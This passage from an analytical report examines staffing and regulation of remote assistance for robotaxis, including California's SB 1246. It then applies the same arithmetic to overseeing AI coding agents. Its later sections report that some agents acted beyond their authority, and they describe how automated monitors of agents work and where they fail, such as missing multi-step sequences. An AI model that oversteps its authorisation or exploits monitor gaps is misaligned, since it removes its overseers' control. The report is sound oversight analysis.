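| Now, if everything else stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 | 6% |
| Now, if the total stayed the same | 6 | 94 | 100 | 6% |
| Now, if the total doubled | 12 | 188 | 200 | 6% |

The cars could need a tenth as much help as they did in 2022, or twice as much. Markey's office notes that Motional's vehicles typically operate with a human on board, so its figures may not apply to a car without one.

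### California's rules in force

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some of these requirements already existed. Nuro told Markey in March that the DMV reviews Nuro's California assistants and adds them to the company's permits, and Zoox cited a state training rule in its own letter.

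The California DMV first proposed a definition of "remote assistant" that companies said did not match industry standards. It then aligned the term with SAE's, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department also abolished disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, immobilized vehicles and miles traveled.

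A 2024 state law also requires companies to keep a phone line for emergency officials, staffed so that someone who can see the car's situation answers within 30 seconds. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before cars clogged San Francisco's streets on Independence Day. Local officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message. A car stuck waiting for a remote assistant would probably break that rule, so the rule indirectly penalizes slow responses.

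Until April the department could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. It can now limit a company's fleet size, speed, operating area or operation in bad weather. If a company's assistants cannot keep up, the department could order the company to run fewer cars, which Zoox says it does voluntarily.

### How a ratio disappeared from SB 1246

Senator Cortese's bill, SB 1246, backed by the service workers' union SEIU, went further. According to *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Cortese's office, the bill aimed in part to end the practice of "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles". That practice doesn't exist at Waymo, the bill's most obvious target, because its agents don't monitor vehicles.

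An early version of California's SB 1246 set the ratio at one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 1246*. The 18 May version set it at one for every five "at all times", with a $5,000 penalty for falling short (California Assembly Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246*, 2026). The industry's trade association argued that the state should wait to see how the 30-second rule worked.

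By 1 July, when California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) reviewed the bill, a duty to have remote staff "able to immediately respond to all calls and incidents" had replaced the ratio. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) does not mention that duty in its summary of the final law. The law, as summarised, requires companies to maintain "communications capacity" for the maximum number of concurrent remote sessions. Communications capacity may mean only network connections. If a session starts when an assistant connects, a company with 20 assistants can never have more than 20 sessions open, however many cars are waiting.

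The rule on where staff work also became narrower. The May version would have required both assistants and drivers to be in the United States and to hold a California license. The transportation committee objected that only California residents can get that license, that the Supreme Court has been skeptical of residency requirements for jobs, and that assistants do not drive. In the final summary, the location rule covers only remote drivers, and their license only has to be valid in California. The location rule does not appear to cover Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who only advise.

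The law, which takes effect on 1 July 2028, addresses the blackout's failures more directly. In a fleetwide failure that could create a traffic hazard or delay emergency crews, a company must immediately tell local dispatchers where its cars are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians to cars that remote staff cannot recover. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes.

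### Florida, Washington and Beijing

Markey wrote in his February letter that only Florida requires remote operators to be in the United States, and that it also requires them to hold a driver's license. He relied on a 2020 research paper for both claims. The effect of such a rule depends on whether "remote operator" includes people who only give advice. A company with centers in the United States and another country could comply by sending requests from Florida to its American staff, without changing who answers requests from Texas.

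No federal standard governed remote assistance when Markey's office finished its report. The office urged policymakers to set "clear safety benchmarks" before the companies expand, but it did not propose a staffing ratio or an answering time. It argued that a car with nobody on board needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup. NHTSA has set terms for one company, Zoox, through an exemption.

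Company practices vary where no rule applies. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. According to Markey's letter, no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober on duty. Waymo gives 45 percent of its agents a random drug and alcohol test every three months, and May Mobility asks its staff before each shift whether they are sober.

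Federal law may also limit state rules. The transportation committee warned that federal law generally preempts inconsistent state vehicle safety standards, which could affect California's plan to approve the design of manual overrides. A rule about how many people work in an office is probably less vulnerable to preemption.

Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport published in December 2023 reportedly allowed fully driverless taxis to run if there was at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February, when it had about 70 on duty. The title "remote safety operator" suggests someone who watches for danger, like Zoox's attentive tacticians, and a limit of three cars per person makes more sense for that job than for answering occasional questions.

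### A fixed ratio

A staffing ratio is most useful when many cars ask for help at once. If every car in a fleet asks in the same minute and each answer takes 30 seconds, a company with one assistant for every five cars can answer them all in two and a half minutes. At Waymo's February fleet ratio of one for every 43 cars, that would take more than 21 minutes. In the blackout example with 800 cars, the May version of SB 1246 would have put 160 assistants on duty instead of 20, enough to answer 320 requests a minute when only 53 were arriving.

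The ratio leaves assistants idle much of the time. If each of the 800 cars spends 3 percent of an ordinary day in sessions, only 24 of the 160 assistants are busy on average. A car that needs help once a week requires as many staff as one that needs it every hour, so a company can't reduce its staff by improving its software. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* similarly objects that the ratio had no connection to requests per hour, trip or mile.

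The evidence for choosing five was also weak. The transportation committee cited a study in which Bogg and Birrell found that the best number of automated vehicles for one person to supervise is five to seven, with short surges of up to nine. People who supervised only three tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and step in, which counts against the bill's original ratio. But the participants were watching vehicles, so the study doesn't show how many cars a remote assistant can serve if they see a car only when it requests help.

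A company could meet a required ratio of assistants to cars without improving safety by hiring people and certifying them only to check whether cars are clean. It could also count the same people several times. Suppose the same 100 assistants serve 500 cars in each of three states. The ratio counted in each state would be one assistant for every five cars, but in a storm that affects all three there would be one for every 15. Lawmakers could prevent both problems by counting only people certified for driving questions and counting each person once.

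### A required answering time

A rule that sets an answering time is based on what a stopped car needs, and it lets a company with better software employ fewer people. But California's 30-second rule applies to calls from emergency officials, and meeting it takes few staff. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in about five hours during the blackout. If those calls had been spread evenly over the evening and had taken five minutes each, three people could have answered about 99 percent of them within 30 seconds. The dispatchers would have reached somebody who could see the car, but the car would have stayed where it was until an agent or a technician got to it.

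Applying the rule to requests from the cars would address the problem more directly, but companies could still meet it in ways that don't help. A company could count a request as answered as soon as it reaches an assistant, as Cruise may have done. Assistants under pressure to answer quickly may also make more mistakes. The agent in Austin who answered "No" about the school bus may have answered quickly, which would have met a rule about speed.

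A company could also set its cars to request help less often, which in the earlier 400-car example halved the requests and doubled the mistakes. With the same staff, that company could meet a required answering time much more easily.

A response-time rule that measures performance over a whole month can allow hours of late answers. Suppose the law requires an answer to 98 percent of requests within 30 seconds over a month, and a fleet sends an average of 1,000 requests an hour. That is 720,000 requests in 30 days, so 14,400 answers may be late. In the blackout example, the assistants clear 40 requests a minute, or 12,000 in five hours. All of those answers could be late, and the company would still comply if few others were late that month. Applying the 98 percent requirement to each hour separately would prevent this.

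### Mandatory reporting of requests

Reporting is the least intrusive of the three approaches, and it would supply the number that Markey could not get. It would also give regulators better evidence for choosing a ratio or an answering time than a study about watching vehicles.

Companies could strongly influence the result, either by improving their figures by making their cars ask for help less often, or by reporting a flattering share, as Motional did. The rule's wording would also affect the figures. The May version of SB 1246 would have required monthly public figures on incidents in which remote staff exercised "control", so any company that says its assistants never control the car could have reported zero.

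The final law requires quarterly data on crashes, obstructions, immobilized vehicles, fleetwide emergencies and technicians' response times. Its summary does not mention requests for remote assistance. Obstruction reports will still reveal some slow answers from remote staff, because a car that waits long enough in a traffic lane becomes an obstruction. A wrong answer that causes no crash or obstruction would probably not appear in the data.

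A better report would give the number of requests people answered, the longest wait in each hour, and the share of answers that changed what the car was about to do. If that share is close to zero, most requests are precautionary, and a company can defend a high number of requests.

Regulators could also test the staff directly. San Francisco has asked for emergency exercises, and California's capacity rule could be the basis for one. The department would ask a company, without notice, to open its maximum number of remote sessions on a Friday evening, and count how many were staffed by a qualified person.

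## Applying the staffing arithmetic to software agents

Like robotaxis, AI agents that write code or run experiments can stop and ask a person for guidance. These agents are programs built on a language model that work through a task by taking actions, such as editing files and running commands. (Waymo also calls its remote staff agents.) In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is about ten times the number of cars Waymo had in February.

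### Thirty thousand agents and one question an hour

Suppose each of 30,000 agents asks one question an hour, and a person takes two minutes to answer it. The offered load is then

$$30{,}000 \times \frac{2}{60} = 1{,}000 \text{ people}$$

Each agent would get help 3.3 percent of the time, which is within the range Cruise gave for its cars. If the company wants to use only 60 people, they can answer 1,800 questions an hour, so each agent can ask only about once every 17 hours.

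This table adds a reserve, using Erlang C and allowing about 10 percent of questions to wait:

| Each agent asks | Questions an hour | People busy on average | People on duty | Agents per person on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every hour | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 29 |
| every 4 hours | 7,500 | 250 | 273 | 110 |
| every 17 hours | 1,800 | 60 | 71 | 420 |
| every 100 hours | 300 | 10 | 15 | 2,000 |

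With exactly 60 people on duty, the load could be no more than about 50, so each agent could ask for help only once every 20 hours. Waymo has 14 to 23 moving vehicles for each person on duty. For one person to serve 420 software agents, the agents would therefore have to need far less help than robotaxis do, or their questions would have to be much quicker to answer.

Approving every action would take even more people than answering hourly questions. The 30,000 agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 1.3 million an hour. If a person spent five seconds on each, about 1,900 people would be busy at any moment.

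### How often agents ask and people step in

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, up from less than 25 minutes in late September.

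Claude Code users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent work without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

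Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The staffing calculation needs the number of questions per hour of agent time, which none of these figures measures. As a rough check, at 3.3 interventions per session, a session would have to run for 55 hours to average one intervention every 17 hours, and most sessions are surely much shorter.

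OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent finishes such a task in an hour, 30,000 agents would need at least 15,000 interventions an hour. At two minutes each, these would keep at least 500 people busy. For 60 people to be enough, each task would have to take an agent more than eight hours. The true load is probably higher, because OpenAI's figure doesn't include failed tasks or the number of interventions per task.

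OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 hours of agent time for every hour of human labor in mid-August, and a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at once. These people also do their own research, so they could handle more than 3.1, but that ratio is far below 420.

### Waiting is usually harmless

A robotaxi that stops to wait for an answer may block an ambulance, whereas a coding agent that stops usually delays only its own task. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent can therefore usually stop before it does damage. Claude Code ends the process if its safety check keeps blocking the agent and no user is available to ask.

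An agent can also keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, submit a question, or work on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If a search succeeds before the person replies, the agent withdraws the question, much as Waymo's cars resolve many of their own requests.

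In the model, having other work can make it better for an agent to ask earlier, because the answer may arrive before that work runs out. So a question may delay another agent even when its own agent isn't waiting for the answer. Wang and colleagues also prove that scoring each agent separately can't always identify the best question to answer next, because that depends on what else is in the queue. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. One OpenAI researcher runs about that many tasks, but a pool serving 30,000 agents would handle far more.

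Some agents can't pause safely. Anthropic found people using agents to trade cryptocurrency, and a trading agent that waits 20 minutes for an answer may lose money while prices move. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave the company's website down.

### Questions only one person can answer

Two minutes is a guess, and the reasons agents stop suggest that it may be too low. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped:

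| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords, access keys or permissions | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last of these resembles a car's request for permission to cross a dark intersection. If questions about choosing between approaches took ten minutes each and all others took two, the average would be 4.8 minutes. Hourly questions from 30,000 agents would then keep 2,400 people busy, compared with 1,000 if every question took two minutes.

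Staffing also depends on who can answer the questions. Any certified Waymo employee can say which lane the cones close. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day, while the other asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. A call center worker who doesn't know the business couldn't answer either question, however well trained.

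Sending each agent's questions only to its owner removes most of the advantage of a large pool. Suppose 3,000 people each have ten agents, and each agent asks one two-minute question an hour. Each person is busy answering only a third of the time, but about 30 percent of the questions have to wait, for nearly three minutes on average. In a common pool of 1,045 people, about 10 percent would wait, for less than three seconds on average. The 3,000 owners can do other work between questions, but they are interrupted every six minutes on average. They also go home, so a question that arrives at seven in the evening may wait until morning.

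Companies could have a shared team handle approvals, access keys and common technical problems around the clock, because these don't depend on what the owner wanted. The owner would still have to deal with choices between approaches and unclear requests, which together make up nearly half of the stops.

### Rejecting a bad answer

A coding agent can detect bad advice more easily than a car can. If a user says that a function is causing the fault, the agent can change the function, run the program's tests and see whether the fault is still there. It can usually undo the change too, whereas a car can't undo passing a school bus because of a remote assistant's wrong answer.

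This works because the agent can test the answer. It can't test a preference, so if a tired manager picks the wrong time zone, the sales report will be wrong even though every test may pass. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check, and that in some fields verifying an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

Even when a user grants permission, an agent may not be allowed to act on it. Claude Code has an automated check, described below, that replaces most approval prompts. The check never allows some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside website, even when a user asks for them. To proceed, the user has to switch the check off or run the command personally. Zoox makes a similar promise about its cars. For less serious actions, a user's clear go-ahead is enough, even if the user gave it carelessly.

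### A shared cause

Thousands of agents may share the same model, services and rules. If a shared access key expires, they may all stop within minutes. Sixty people on duty would need almost 17 hours to answer 30,000 two-minute questions, and even 1,045 people would need nearly an hour.

If a shared key expired, the agents would all ask for the same thing, and one administrator could renew it for all of them. Waymo had to change its software before it could alert all its cars to a blackout at once. Software agents already share a network, so a company can answer identical questions once if it has built a way to group them beforehand.

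A fault in the safety check could cause a surge that is harder to resolve, because each block would concern a different task. In August, Anthropic's internal monitor blocked one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. If an update made it block one in 250, there would be about 5,400 blocks an hour. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 179 people, compared with about one before the update.

### Can people take in the situation?

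People needed 7 to 12 seconds of video to take in the layout of a traffic scene. An agent that has worked for an hour may have read dozens of files and tried several approaches, so nobody can grasp its situation that quickly. People often answer an agent's requests quickly anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command.

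Anthropic tested whether people read these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

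The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Even so, the decline over a session is worrying for a shared team. In the 71-person example, each person answers about 25 questions an hour and would reach 50 in about two hours.

People are more careful with some kinds of question than others. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe what the agent is about to do in terms the user can judge. That suggests designing agents to ask fewer, larger questions, but these take longer than two minutes to answer well, which raises the load again.

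### Do agents know when to ask?

An agent should ask when the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, lists the drawbacks as interrupting the user, delaying the work and losing their trust by asking too much. The rule works only if the agent can tell that something is missing.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, such as the goal or the source of the data, and supplied it at different points in a software agent's work. On the set of tasks with the clearest results, agents that never learned the goal had a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The chance was 78 percent if they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50 percent if they learned it 30 percent of the way through. By 70 percent of the way,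 learning it no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway. The exact numbers are uncertain because each group had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time the first two asked about the goal, the answer had lost most of its value.

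Companies have since released newer models, which may do better. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks questions more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic adds that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A staffing calculation doesn't reveal this problem. A company that ran 30,000 agents like Gemini 3 Flash would need nobody to answer questions, so its staffing costs would look excellent. Staffing costs also looked excellent for the 400-car fleet whose cars requested help only when their confidence was very low.

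### Software that watches the agents

In 2026 some agents also acted beyond their authority without asking, so developers added monitors that don't rely on the agent to recognize a problem.

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, became the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Before the agent runs a risky type of command, a separate model checks whether the user has authorized it. If not, the model blocks the command and returns the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

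The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary commands and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

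Checking commands one at a time can miss a series of steps that are each acceptable but together do something the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far in a session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misconduct with the monitor on and judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The first version interrupted users too often, so OpenAI has been adjusting it.

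Anthropic checks agents' work in two layers on its internal platform. A monitor screens every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. A second system reads the records of agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. That review passes about 50 to people. At ten minutes per record, people would need about eight hours to review those 50, while reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

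The saving depends on the accuracy of the automated review, which discards about 99,950 records a week. Anthropic could test it by having people read a random sample of the discarded records. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, the usual statistical limit would still allow problems in up to 1 percent, or about 1,000 records a week. Reading the sample would take 50 hours, much longer than reading the 50 records that the software selected.

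Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists Anthropic's three monitoring measures as coverage, latency and escalation rate. The escalation rate counts what the monitors flag, not the questions the agents ask, so the company has published only part of what the staffing calculation needs. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, writes that OpenAI will begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI.

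Monitoring also uses computing power. Tech Policy Press argues that companies should monitor high-stakes work heavily and the rest lightly, because an agent that summarizes meeting notes doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that checks loan applications. It reports that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of a different set of safety filters from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive analysis only on suspicious cases.

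### Does oversight by request scale?

One argument for staffing software agents lightly is that most of them can wait safely, so a slow answer does not become an emergency. Agents can also look up many answers themselves and withdraw questions they no longer need answered. Monitors can catch some of the trouble the agents miss, though this takes a few dozen human reviews a week. Interventions per session at Anthropic fell by 39 percent in four months while the agents got better at hard tasks. If that continues, a rate of one question every 17 hours may be close.

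But interventions may not keep falling, because companies use better agents for harder work. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, and OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating longer and harder tasks. If an agent needs half as much help on a given task but takes on tasks that need twice as much, it asks as often as before. Users may also want more questions than the staffing arithmetic allows. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long projects, participants wrote extensive conditions for when an AI should check in with them, partly to slow it down so they could keep up.

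Besides answering agents' questions, people also have to review their work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If each of 30,000 agents produced one change a day that took a person 15 minutes to review, the reviews alone would occupy about 940 people full time. Skipping the reviews would save that time, but they also let people find mistakes the agents never asked about.

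Experienced users don't rely on agents asking for help, either. They interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners, which they can do only because they are following the work. Someone with three or four agents can check each one several times an hour, but checking 420 agents once, at one minute each, would take seven hours.
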